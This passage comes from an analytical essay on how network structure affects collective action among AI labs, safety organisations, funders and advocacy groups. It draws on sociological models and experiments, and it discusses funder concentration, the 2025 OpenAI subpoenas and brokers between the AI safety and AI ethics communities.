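Members also do not always punish the behaviour a regulator wants them to punish. *Formal Models of Collective Action* (Oliver, 1993) describes models by the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn in which an outside authority penalises a whole group for any member's offence. Depending on the conditions, members press one another to comply or to resist. Labs with close ties could in principle enforce a safety rule on each other or unite against the regulator that wrote it. Close partners may also be lenient with each other. *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (Oliver and Marwell, 2001) cites a model by Flache and Macy in which people come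 to exchange approval in pairs instead of pushing each other to contribute to the group.

### Having a tie and being able to use it

The best-known model in favour of density comes from Marwell, Oliver and Prahl's *Social Networks and Collective Action* (1988), which has the same main title as Siegel's paper. They imagined a city that has just ordered its employees to live within its limits. The 400 employees who live outside would all gain from an exemption, whether or not they campaigned for it. One of them organises a campaign by asking contacts to promise some of their time, which they give only if enough people agree.

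Researchers had often confused the number of ties with the cost of using them, and Marwell and colleagues separated the two. In their imaginary city of Mu, employees average ten ties each and pay for every phone call to one another. Employees in Sigma also average ten ties, but their calls are local and cheap. Employees in Rho average fifteen ties and pay the same charges as in Mu. Mu clearly has the worst prospects for collective action, but it is not obvious whether its employees should hold parties to meet more colleagues, as in Rho, or print a telephone directory to make it cheaper to reach the ones they know.

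If all the employees are alike and each has 0.06 units of time and money, a campaign that needs 1 unit to be certain of success needs 17 contributors. The organiser uses her own 0.06 units to contact people. If each contact takes 0.006 units, she can recruit only ten people, so knowing thirty rather than ten doesn't help her. Ten recruits give the campaign a slightly better than even chance of success. To recruit 17, she needs at least 17 ties, and each contact must take no more than about 0.0035 units.

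The answer changes when some employees have much more to give than others, or care much more about the result. Marwell and colleagues simulated 2,794 such groups and compared them with 1,900 cases in which all members had the same resources and interest. The figures below show how many standard deviations total contributions changed when each factor rose by one standard deviation.

| | Cost of using a tie | Density |
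|---|---|---|
| Members have equal resources and interest | −0.78 | 0.22 |
| Members differ | −0.29 | 0.56 |

When a group's members differ widely in how much they can contribute, an organiser may need only a few large contributors. The time and money each contact takes then matter less, and knowing the right people matters more. She is more likely to know them if she has more ties. AI organisations differ very widely in what they can contribute, so on this model a campaigner with no way to reach a lab should prioritise making contact with one over reducing the time and money spent communicating with existing allies.

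That advice probably does not extend to organisations that already know each other well. The typical employee in these simulations could recruit between one and ten of the other 399, so the result applies to people who know almost nobody and get to know a few more. The leading labs and evaluators are already much more closely connected than that. Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops creates few new ties, but it could make existing ones much easier to use, which is the change from Mu to Sigma.

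In the model, an extra tie also cannot do harm, because it gives the organiser one more person to ask and she can ignore anybody who has little to offer. She knows in advance who will say yes, so no campaign fails after it has started. Outside the model, a new contact who does nothing may discourage the people who know them.

### Gould's model: who gives first

Roger Gould built this kind of discouragement into a model he published in 1993, which Oliver and Marwell summarise. Gould assumed that people dislike being exploited and also dislike looking like exploiters. Each person therefore gives a fraction of what their contacts give on average:

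*contribution now* = λ × *average contribution of contacts in the previous round*

The fraction λ ranges from 0, where a person gives nothing regardless of what others do, to 1, where they match the average exactly. One person starts contributing while everyone else still gives nothing, and the others adjust round by round until the amounts settle.

A small example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the six organisations in the earlier star, with the evaluator at its centre, can each put staff time into a joint safety project. The first contributor always gives 1 unit, and each of the others gives 80 per cent of the average that its contacts give.

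If the evaluator gives 1 unit first and each of the other five sees only that contribution, each gives 0.8 and the total is 5. If all six get to know one another, each of the five also sees the other four, who began at zero and give less than the evaluator. The five contributions then settle at 0.44 each, and the total falls to 3.2.

If the union gives first instead, more ties help. In the star, the evaluator sees one generous contact and four that give little, so its own giving settles at 0.33 and sets only a weak example for the rest. Once all six know one another, the other five can all see the union's example directly.

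| First contributor | Total in the star | Total when all six have ties |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, at the centre | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Union, at the edge | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Gould's general results follow the same pattern. Total contributions rise steadily with density if the first contributor sits at a random place in the network, and more slowly if that person is the least central. If the first contributor is the most central person, contributions rise quickly while the network is sparse, reach a much higher level, and then fall as density increases further.

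Kim and Bearman's model, which Oliver and Marwell also discuss, supports the same conclusion. Its actors become more interested through contact with contributors who care more than they do, and less interested through contact with non-contributors who care less. Collective action occurs only if the people who care most also tend to be central in the network.

Introducing hesitant members to each other may therefore weaken a campaign whose most committed member already has ties to everyone. How far this applies to AI depends on whether organisations care about fairness as the people in Gould's model do. An NGO may well look at how many staff its partners lend to a joint project before deciding how many to lend itself, but a lab has stronger reasons than fairness to consider when deciding whether to delay a product.

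### Experiments with real people

*Cooperation in Networked Collective-Action Groups* describes an experiment that compared two kinds of ties. In some groups, participants could only see what their contacts contributed to a shared benefit. In others, they could also punish contacts who gave too little. When participants could only see contributions, dense networks raised cooperation in small groups but not in larger ones. When they could also punish, larger groups gained the most from density.

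One possible reason is that people who can see a free rider but can't punish them can respond only by giving less themselves, which also hurts the contributors. The larger the group, the more often someone will have cause to do this, whereas punishment hurts only the free rider. If the pattern carries over to AI, four leading labs might keep an agreement with just good information about one another, while an agreement among hundreds of developers would need penalties. But the experiment involved individuals, and a penalty that deters a person may not deter a company.

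*Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) tested the narrower idea that people cooperate more when their contacts also know one another. Players were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each game had 24 players and ten rounds. In every round, each player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a pool shared with five neighbours. The pool grew before the players divided it, so everyone did best if all contributed, but each player gained by holding back.

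Suri and Watts varied only how the ties were arranged. Every player had five neighbours, so all the networks had the same density, 0.22. At one extreme, the players formed four separate groups of six, with everyone in a group tied to everyone else in it. At the other, players had randomly assigned neighbours, who were seldom tied to each other. In 23 games across five such networks, contributions fell over time in much the same way, with no significant difference between networks in any round. However, with only three to eight games on each network, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

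Suri and Watts then placed four computer-controlled players in each of 30 further games. The human players gave more when these players always gave everything and less when they gave nothing, so people did respond to their neighbours. Where two neighbours also knew each other, their contributions became more alike but no larger on average.

In a last series of 20 games, the generous computer players sat in adjacent pairs. People with two of them as neighbours gave more than people with none but less than people with only one, apparently because so much generosity tempted them to free ride. People two steps from a computer player gave slightly less than players in the same positions had given in games without computers. Cooperation did not spread beyond immediate neighbours, so a campaign that relied on people passing a good example along would have failed here.

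However, these players faced the free-riding game and could not talk, punish each other or choose new partners. Suri and Watts note that influence should spread further in coordination games, where each person has a clear reason to match their neighbours. If labs are in an assurance game, ties could help them more than they helped these players.

*A structurational group decision-making perspective on the commons dilemma* (2021) used another online game to compare dense and sparse networks, and also varied whether messages appealed to a group identity. The hypothesis was that dense networks would do better, but people gave more in sparse ones. Messages about a common identity also raised contributions. The study advised managers to watch for communication overload. Overload may explain why dense networks did worse, since a person who hears from everybody may take in less of what anyone says,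 but the comparison of networks does not by itself show that it was the cause.

### Credibility and search in American estuaries

Scholz and colleagues studied organisations that, unlike players in a lab experiment, have budgets, lawyers and a history with one another. These were government agencies, environmental groups, researchers and businesses concerned with 22 US estuaries, where rivers meet the sea. Each agency controls only part of an estuary, so one town's sewage can spoil another agency's beaches. Cooperation would often benefit both, but it takes time to arrange and a partner may not do its share.

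Scholz and colleagues compare two explanations of what limits collaboration. If the main obstacle is credibility, meaning that organisations do not trust partners to keep their word, then organisations whose contacts all know one another should collaborate most. If it is search, meaning that organisations do not know who would make a good partner, then those with contacts in different circles should do better. For example, an agency whose three contacts know only each other can learn what those three know. If each contact also passes on news from a different outside organisation, the agency can learn from six.

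The researchers surveyed 508 people from 401 organisations in 1999 and again in 2001. They asked which organisations each person dealt with at least every three months, and which of seven kinds of joint activity the person's organisation had done in the past year. The activities ranged from giving another organisation information to sharing the work of issuing permits. The average organisation had done nearly five of the seven.

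The results favoured search. Other things being equal, organisations with the most contacts had done about two and a half more kinds of activity than those with the fewest. Organisations that were most often on the shortest routes between others had done about one and a half more than those that were least often on them. Organisations whose contacts all knew one another had done slightly fewer than those whose contacts were all strangers to one another, but this difference was too uncertain to say much about.

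The number of contacts an organisation had was the strongest predictor in the study, and the whole network becomes denser if every organisation gains contacts. Having contacts who also knew one another did not help, but this is not evidence against ties in general.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Only the 2001 survey asked detailed questions about contacts, and it asked about collaboration at the same time, so busy collaborators may have become central through their joint projects. Scholz and colleagues tested for this effect and did not find it, but the test for central position came close to significance.

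They also suspected that their result would apply less in settled fields where organisations mainly carry out existing policy. For AI, the kind of joint action may matter more than the age of the field. An NGO that wants to campaign with a union has to find one, much as an estuary agency has to find partners, but the four largest American labs can find each other easily. If they agreed to slow down, each would need to know that the others were keeping their word, so shared contacts who could report a breach would be more useful to them than new acquaintances.

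### What density costs

Ties take time to maintain, and the number needed for full density grows much faster than the number of organisations. Connecting every pair takes 15 ties among six organisations and 66 among twelve. Much of the information the additional ties carry is duplicated. If three partners in a close group report that a lab has skipped a safety test, they may all have heard it from the same former employee, in which case their agreement does not confirm the report.

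Duplication is sometimes worthwhile. Scholz and colleagues cite research by Carpenter, Esterling and Lazer on Washington lobbyists, who preferred contacts who knew one another even though this brought them less new information. The explanation was that lobbyists need news quickly, and it is more likely to arrive in time if several people can deliver it. The same would apply to a warning that someone is trying to break into labs' computers.

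Conformity is harder to notice from inside a group. Oliver describes Johnson and Feinberg's computer models of how crowds reach agreement. In these models, people move towards the opinions of those nearby, but those who disagree also tend to drift away, so the remaining crowd looks more united than the original one was. Oliver thought the same could happen in organisations and loose coalitions. If a sceptical NGO stops coming to a coalition's meetings, the remaining members may mistake its absence for consensus.

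Close groups can also push their members too far. In Heckathorn's example, which Oliver calls his best, neighbours' consideration and pressure on one another drive up the standard of gardening on a street until everybody is worse off. A close group of safety organisations might similarly keep raising its demands to prove it is serious, and a close group of engineers might keep speeding up releases for the same reason.

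*Public goods games on any population structure* (2026) identifies a different danger, using a mathematical model in which actors imitate others who are doing better. Cooperation can't emerge in the model if everyone has ties to everyone, even when contributors get back at least as much as they put in. This is probably because free riders get the same share of the benefits without contributing, so they always look like the better example to follow. A star network, in which one central actor has ties to all the others and they have none to each other, can promote cooperation in the model.

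Finally, dense groups may shut other people out, because time spent on another contact in the same circle leaves less time for contacts outside it. But density inside a group need not have this effect. Baldassarri and Diani (2007) found that civic associations in Glasgow and Bristol formed dense clusters held together by a strong sense of shared identity, with fewer and more practical ties between clusters. Those associations had close allies and could still work with others.

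### Agreement that nobody else accepts

A hard case for density is a close group that agrees quickly on something no outsider will accept. Suppose six research institutes share staff and funders and meet every week. Within two weeks they agree that labs should stop training models above a certain size. Six other organisations, including labs, unions and a government department, reject the proposal.

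Density explains the speed well. Each institute hears the same arguments from several colleagues it trusts, and any institutes that disagree may already have left. Density may also explain why the institutes are surprised when the others refuse. In the estuary study, people whose contacts all knew one another thought there was more agreement among everyone involved in the estuary, not only within their own circle. How much agreement they perceived was not significantly related to how much their organisations collaborated.

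A single density figure for all twelve organisations would hide the problem. Suppose the six institutes have nine ties among themselves, the six outsiders are tied only in three separate pairs, and no tie connects the two groups. That makes 12 ties out of a possible 66, a density of 0.18. Density would rise to 0.27 whether the institutes added the six ties missing among themselves or made one tie to each outsider.

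In Siegel's formula, an outsider whose only contact is another outsider that has not joined has an external motivation of −1, and more ties among the institutes do not change that. If the outsider gains one tie to an institute, half of its contacts support the proposal and the figure rises to −0.5. An outsider with an internal motivation of 0.6 would then join. But an outsider that thinks the proposal is wrong has an internal motivation of zero or less, and no number of ties will bring it in. The institutes would have to change the proposal, and would have done better to talk to the outsiders before settling the text.

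Whether the outsiders' refusal matters depends on what the group wants to do. Marwell and colleagues point out that collective action needs enough interested people with enough resources, but seldom needs everyone. Four labs that agree to warn each other about break-ins can start the same day, even if no NGO approves. If the same labs agree on how much risk from a new model is acceptable, they can apply the standard to themselves, but they cannot make a government adopt it or a union trust it. The six institutes are in a weaker position than the labs because they do not train the models they want to stop, so their agreement has no effect until at least one organisation outside the group acts on it.

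## Centralisation: convenors, funders and single points of failure

Networks of the same density can differ in how centralised they are. Marwell and colleagues also varied centralisation in their simulations of city employees, described in the previous section. They found that more centralisation always helped. They had expected a moderate amount to work best, so they had to work out an explanation after seeing the results.

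### How a well-connected organiser succeeds

In the imaginary city of Delta, one employee sits on the county school board and holds half of all the ties among the 400 employees who want an exemption from the residence rule. Epsilon has as many ties, but they run through dozens of churches, clubs and school districts, and nobody has many. Delta's campaign will struggle if that employee is incompetent or uninterested. In Epsilon many people could start a campaign, but none of them can easily reach a large share of the others.

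Delta has an advantage partly because a campaign needs one organiser who can reach enough people, so the size of the largest personal network matters more than the average. Marwell and colleagues calculated this effect for groups whose members had equal resources and interest. When all members also had the same number of ties, 79 per cent of groups failed completely and none was certain to succeed. When the number of ties varied, 37 per cent failed and 11 per cent were certain to succeed. The advantage disappears if the average member knows enough people to run a campaign.

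It also helps if an organiser can concentrate on the people who can contribute most, an ability Marwell and colleagues call selectivity. Suppose ten organisations want a joint safety campaign that needs 12 weeks of staff time. One could lend 8 weeks, another 6, and the other eight 1 week each, and all will agree if the total reaches 12. The organiser has time to approach only two others and lends no staff itself. There are 20 ties, each allowing one organisation to approach another.

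| | Ties spread evenly | One convenor |
|---|---|---|
| Ties of the best-connected organisation | 2 | 9 |
| Ties of the other nine | 2 each | 11 in total |
| Staff time a small organiser can raise | 4.7 weeks on average | 14 weeks, if it is the convenor |
| Chance that somebody can raise 12 weeks | About 1 in 5 | Certain |

The convenor is one of the eight small organisations. It can choose from all nine others, so it approaches the two large contributors, which lend 7 weeks each on average, three times the average for the nine. When ties are spread evenly and at random, an organiser has only two contacts and succeeds only if they are the two large contributors. If all nine could lend equal amounts, the convenor's wider choice would give it no advantage.

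The example also shows the risk of relying on a convenor. If the convenor is not interested, only 11 ties remain. If these are spread as evenly as possible, two organisations have two ties each, and the chance that either knows both large contributors is at most about 1 in 18. In that case, the group would have been better off with no convenor and evenly spread ties.

In Marwell and colleagues' simulations, centralisation helped less when members differed more in how much they cared, because the best-connected member was then more likely to be indifferent. But its effect never became negative. If each of 400 members has a 1 per cent chance of being able to organise a successful campaign, the chance that at least one can is 98 per cent. Among ten organisations it is about 10 per cent, so an indifferent convenor is a greater risk in a small field.

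### Assumptions that fail for organisations

Selectivity depends on knowing who will contribute, and organisers in the model always know this. Marwell and colleagues expected selectivity to be weaker with partial information and to vanish with none, since an organiser who knows nothing can only pick people at random. Funders of AI safety have partial information at best. Thezvi has three times helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi wrote that even working well beyond the required hours left no way to investigate all the promising applications seriously.

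The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing and that contributions can be added together. But a lab and an NGO may want different laws, and no number of NGOs can replace a missing lab. Some mechanism must also ensure that everyone who agrees to contribute does so. Custom or social pressure can be enough among city employees, but competing labs would need something stronger.

Finally, the model allows only one campaign at a time. Real convenors may compete for the same signatories, and Marwell and colleagues acknowledged that rival campaigns could hurt each other. But they found that selectivity works whatever contributors' motives, whether conviction or liking for the organiser, as long as some can give much more than others.

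### Mental health services in four cities

In a 1995 study, Keith Provan and Brinton Milward compared the networks of agencies that served people with severe mental illness in Akron, Albuquerque, Providence and Tucson. To judge how well each network worked, they asked samples of clients, their families and their case managers how the clients were doing.

Providence did best of the four cities. Its agencies coordinated their work mainly through one strong mental health centre, and Provan and Milward concluded that this centralisation mattered more than the overall density of ties. But they also credited stable arrangements, adequate money and direct control by the state, and four cities are too few to separate the effects of these four factors. Raab set out to replicate the study with more data in *Heading towards a Network Theory of Effectiveness*, and pointed out that few researchers had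 tried anything similar.

The agencies in Providence were also delivering services that were already funded, whereas Marwell and colleagues studied how to recruit contributors. The Providence findings are therefore more relevant to a shared system for testing AI models, centred on a government institute, than to an open letter.

### What happens when someone attacks the centre

An organisation at the centre of a network, often called a hub, can do damage without meaning to. If it misjudges a lab's safety record, everyone who relies on it may repeat the mistake. Anyone who gains control of its money or its access to labs also gains influence over the organisations that depend on it. The hub is also an obvious target for opponents who want to weaken the network.

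*When Does Repression Work?* (2011) adds an opponent, such as a government or militia, to Siegel's model of participation. In each round, people decide whether to take part, and then the opponent removes some of those who do, for instance by imprisoning them. It either picks participants at random or starts with those who have the most ties.

Once every organisation has joined, removing one can end participation in the star from earlier sections, but not in the two linked triangles. Suppose the evaluator at the centre of the star has an internal motivation of 1.1 and the other five organisations have 0.7. If an opponent removes the evaluator, the other five have no contacts left, so their external motivation falls to −1 and they all stop. If the opponent removes a lab instead, the other five organisations carry on. In the linked triangles, removing any one organisation leaves each of the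 others with at least one contact, and all those contacts are still taking part, so nobody else stops. However, if the first organisation to join is removed before any others follow, participation ends in either network.

Siegel's simulations of larger populations showed the same difference. In one run, 200 people belonged to a network with a few well-connected leaders, only some of whom favoured the cause. Participation stayed below 24 per cent and had ended by the time the opponent had removed 36 people. The leaders who had not taken part remained in the network and discouraged their followers. In a run with ten villages of 20 people each, the opponent removed 38 people, more than half of them from one village. That village disappeared, but the structure of the rest of the network changed much less.

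Networks with powerful leaders do not always collapse when an opponent targets those leaders. When all the leaders strongly favoured taking part, those who remained kept the followers involved, and participation stayed high unless repression was very harsh. Removing people at random did little harm even to networks with divided leaders, because most of those removed had few ties.

Repression can also backfire. When Siegel assumed that people became angry if someone they knew was removed, even a little anger could triple participation in a network with divided leaders, because removing a leader angers many people at once. In village networks, anger had this effect only if there were enough ties between villages to spread it.

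Siegel compared the model with Iraq's January 2005 election. Grand Ayatollah Ali Sistani wanted people to vote. His network had a more united leadership than that of his rival Muqtada al-Sadr, and his aims received far more support. Siegel acknowledged that the data could not rule out other explanations, such as different levels of support before the election.

### Who pays for AI safety

Donors had given less than $5 billion to AI safety in total by mid-2026, according to a best guess in 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. A few funders distribute most of the money. The figures below for the Survival and Flourishing Fund come from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The rest come from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) and are often estimates.

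| Funder | Amount | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion in 2025 for all causes; full AI safety total not public | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025; about $177 million in the first half of 2026 | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion planned for 2026 for all causes | A large stake in OpenAI |
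| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million planned for 2026 | Its own assets |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million in 2025, 86 per cent of it for AI, among 89 organisations | Jaan Tallinn |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $6 million a year in the past | Donations |

The bulletin calls Coefficient the biggest funder by far, and Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, says it gives AI safety at least ten times as much as almost any other funder. This is plausible for the smaller funds but no longer for Longview. Longview directed nearly $180 million in the first half of 2026, and ten times that would be well above what Coefficient gave to all its causes in 2025.

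A better test of concentration, proposed by Lewars, is whether anyone could replace a grantee's main funder if it withdrew. Lewars thinks nobody could replace Coefficient for many of its grantees. Lewars has also sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. This is first-hand evidence that Coefficient influences groups even when it issues no instructions, though Lewars runs a firm that advises donors and declares an interest.

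Coefficient also shapes what organisations propose. It finds most of its grants through its own research instead of waiting for applications. One of its grantmakers, in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, described spending most of their time trying to elicit better proposals. This approach can direct money to good projects that nobody else had thought of. But the same grantmaker called Coefficient's strategy for technical safety "currently underdeveloped", so many organisations may be following an unfinished plan.

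With more funders, fewer good projects would go unfunded, but more harmful ones would get money. Suppose each funder has a 40 per cent chance of rejecting a good project and a 5 per cent chance of backing a harmful one. With one funder, 40 per cent of good projects get no money and 5 per cent of harmful ones are funded. With five funders deciding independently, only 1 per cent of good projects find no backer, but 23 per cent of harmful ones find at least one. Lewars replies that a handful of funders can compare notes to avoid backing harmful projects. That should help, but the more they follow one another's advice, the more likely they are to reject the same good projects.

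Their money is also less independent than it looks from the number of funders. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily invested in AI, as lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation obviously are. If AI companies lost most of their value, these donors could all have less to give at the same time. A commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter much, because AI safety money would be less valuable if AI had stalled. However, grantees would still have to pay staff they had already hired.

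The next large donors are even closer to the labs. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares and its seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of theirs. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that the founders' pledges alone were worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. That was nearly ten times everything Coefficient had ever given away. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Nobody yet knows how much of this money will go to AI safety.

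### Who starts the joint statements

A few convenors organised most of the best-known statements on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety wrote the one-sentence May 2023 statement on extinction risk and now supports Team Human. In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety, with The Future Society and an AI centre at Berkeley, launched a call for international red lines. "Pacing the Frontier" is the main exception among the best-known statements. Smaller, less well-known efforts may have more varied origins.

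The extinction statement shows the value of choosing signatories selectively. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it alongside leading academics, and their names drew far more attention than a longer list of NGOs would have. The same statement would have had little effect if its convenor had lacked access to those people.

Organising a statement this way lets the convenor control its wording and choose whom to ask. Supporters who prefer a different text can sign or decline, but few could get the same people to sign a rival statement. Having several convenors does not necessarily remove the single point of failure, because convenors who depend on the same funders could lose funding at the same time.

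### Whether the new organisations share founders and funders

Bernholz and Blake built their database of AI civil society to test two hypotheses. The first, mentioned earlier, is that a small group is behind many new organisations. The second is that the field contains unusually many hybrids, meaning organisations with different names and legal forms but shared founders, funders or employees. They did most of the research between July and November 2023, using news articles and the websites of organisations and funders. They share the database on request, but they report no results for either hypothesis in their public description of it.

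The method could also make the first hypothesis look truer than it is. A researcher who looks for organisations on funders' websites will find those with major funders more easily than those without. A fair test would need a sample drawn some other way. It would also need a comparison with another young field, because new nonprofits often share funders.

There is some evidence that one part of the field has common origins. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the early work on catastrophic AI risk to two organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also introduced DeepMind's founders to his institute's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. But Campos and Schiff distinguish this community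 from the larger one concerned with bias, privacy and jobs, so this history can't confirm a hypothesis about both communities.

More AI safety organisations may come to share a funder. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. If it succeeds, the field will gain organisations that address neglected problems, and some will probably depend on Coefficient from the start.

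### The subpoenas of 2025

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, legally demanding documents or testimony. It did so as part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a rival AI business, sought to stop the company's planned restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven recipients, from The Midas Project, a very small watchdog, to the San Francisco Foundation, a large charitable funder.

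Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home for private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. He accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI wanted to know every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Both groups denied that Musk funded them.

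OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case. He also said that several organisations had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. He described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation.

On this account, OpenAI suspected that a rival was acting as a hidden hub, and asking the groups about their funding was a reasonable way to find out. It is less clear why OpenAI needed a list of the journalists the groups had spoken to. Such a request can damage a network even if the group never complies, because sources and partners may be less willing to talk to a group that might have to reveal their names.

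A subpoena costs an organisation staff time and legal fees, which is a milder penalty than the removal in Siegel's simulations. Siegel reports that milder penalties reduce participation in a similar pattern. Encode and The Midas Project both went public, and Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, openly criticised the company's actions. This looks somewhat like the backlash in Siegel's simulations. However, as with failed petitions, groups that quietly gave up would leave little trace, so the known cases probably make the pressure look less effective than it was.

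### The charge of undue influence

One complaint about the main funders is that their money narrows the range of ideas. Campos and Schiff cite the charge that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and attribute this partly to the influence of the rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning. They also describe the growing role of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. An organisation can be honest about its funding and still overlook a problem because everyone it deals with has the same intellectual influences.

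The other complaint is that funders have hidden interests. Tuna and Moskovitz bought a stake in Anthropic in 2021, and their foundation had given $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coefficient, their main channel for giving, made a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the July 2026 breach. Somebody who wanted to discredit Redwood's findings could point out that its funder's main donors had backed OpenAI's closest rival. That could make the findings easier to dismiss, though it would not show any error in the investigation.

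Some of the press depends on the same funders. Transformer, which covers AI policy, discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that another nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was also paying for coverage of AI. Disclosure lets readers judge the coverage with the funding in mind, but a grantee may still hesitate to investigate its funder.

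Coefficient's size also attracts criticism over matters unrelated to AI. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* reported criticism of the group's past grants for criminal justice reform. A spokesperson replied that the grants aimed to improve public safety, reduce government spending and keep families together, and that the group stopped making them in 2021. An AI safety organisation that took no part in that work could still lose political support because it has the same funder.

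The funders respond to concerns about conflicts of interest by saying they have given up any personal profit. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake, estimated at $500 million in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year. Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that this was partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple can no longer gain personally from those shares, but their charities will still have more to give if Anthropic does well.

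Coefficient Giving says it wants more funders in the field, partly because it finds excellent projects that Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation chooses not to support. Lewars quotes Coefficient's claim that it can usually point outside donors to projects two to five times as cost-effective as the foundation's own marginal spending on AI safety. Donors who follow those recommendations would make grantees less dependent on one fortune, but Coefficient would still be choosing the projects. Anthropic's newly rich employees could choose for themselves, but groups that scrutinise the labs would then depend less on Coefficient and more on the share price of Anthropic, one of the companies they are supposed to watch.

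## Brokers between separate communities

A convenor can recruit only the people it can reach, and the researchers who worry about AI belong to two communities with few ties between them. AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep powerful systems under control, while AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that existing systems cause, such as discrimination and surveillance. Some people have worked with both communities and could act as brokers. Network research suggests that one broker is often enough to carry news between groups but may not persuade a cautious group to take a risk.

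### Weak ties, structural holes and wide bridges

Granovetter (1973, *The Strength of Weak Ties*) judged the strength of a tie by how much time two people spend together, how strongly they feel, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. If Maria is close to both Ben and Carla, Ben and Carla will probably meet. Granovetter assumed for simplicity that they always do. Under that assumption, a strong tie is almost never the only link between two groups, because close friends have other friends in common who also connect the groups. The ties that connect separate groups are nearly always weak, so acquaintances often bring news that close friends don't have.

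Granovetter thought this might explain why the Italian community in Boston's West End never formed an organisation to fight the redevelopment that destroyed it, while Charlestown, another working-class area, organised successfully. West Enders spent most of their free time with the same relatives and friends, few worked in the area, and hardly any joined associations. Charlestown had many associations and most of its men worked locally, so residents had more ways to meet people outside their own circle. Those who had never met a local leader could then ask an acquaintance whether to trust that person. Granovetter called this explanation speculative because nobody had mapped either network.

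The sociologist Ronald Burt was more interested in the gap between groups, which he called a structural hole. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) argued that people in the same group tend to think and behave alike, so someone with contacts in several groups knows more ways of doing things. A tie across the hole, whether strong or weak, is valuable because few other people have one.

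This gives some brokers a reason to keep the groups apart. Kwon et al. (2020) note in *Network Brokerage* that brokers may use their position for private or collective goals. For example, a consultant whom labs pay to explain their critics might lose business if the labs and critics talked directly.

Granovetter and Burt wrote mainly about information, which a person can get from a single contact. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, pointed out that people often want to see several others act before they do something demanding, risky or controversial. They called the spread of such behaviour a complex contagion. People may wait because joining will be worthwhile only when enough others have joined. They also find a claim more credible when several contacts vouch for it, and an unusual act more legitimate when their friends have done it. Excitement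 can spread through a crowd in a similar way.

Hearing from one contact many times is no substitute for hearing from several. A director who wants to see two other organisations act first will not be persuaded by 20 calls from one of them. Colds spread differently, because each meeting with the same infected person adds to the risk. If somebody has a 10 per cent chance of catching a cold at each meeting with an infected colleague, 20 meetings raise the chance to 88 per cent.

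Centola and Macy therefore measured the width of a bridge, meaning the number of ties that connect two groups. *Complex contagions* (2022) observes that wide bridges usually consist of strong ties, although they can also span long distances, as on Facebook. So weak ties are useful for learning what another community is doing, but strong ties may be necessary to get it to join in.

### One broker and three institutes

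Suppose three ethics groups have promised to refuse money from any lab that does not publish its safety tests. Three safety institutes that take money from labs are considering the same promise. Each institute knows the other two and will make the promise only after two of its contacts have. A university centre with ties to all six organisations is the only link between the two communities.

When an ethics group hears that a lab has withdrawn a model, it tells the centre, the centre tells the institutes, and everybody knows by the evening. But the promise stops at the centre, which makes it readily because three of its contacts already have. Each institute then has only one contact that has made the promise, so none of them joins.

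A second centre with the same ties would give every institute the two contacts it needs. Direct ties between ethics groups and institutes can also be enough, depending on which groups and institutes they connect.

| Link between the two communities | Institutes that hear the news | Institutes that make the promise |
|---|---|---|
| One centre with ties to everyone | 3 | 0 |
| Two centres with ties to everyone | 3 | 3 |
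| Three direct ties, one to each institute | 3 | 0 |
| Three direct ties, two to one institute and one to another | 3 | 3 |

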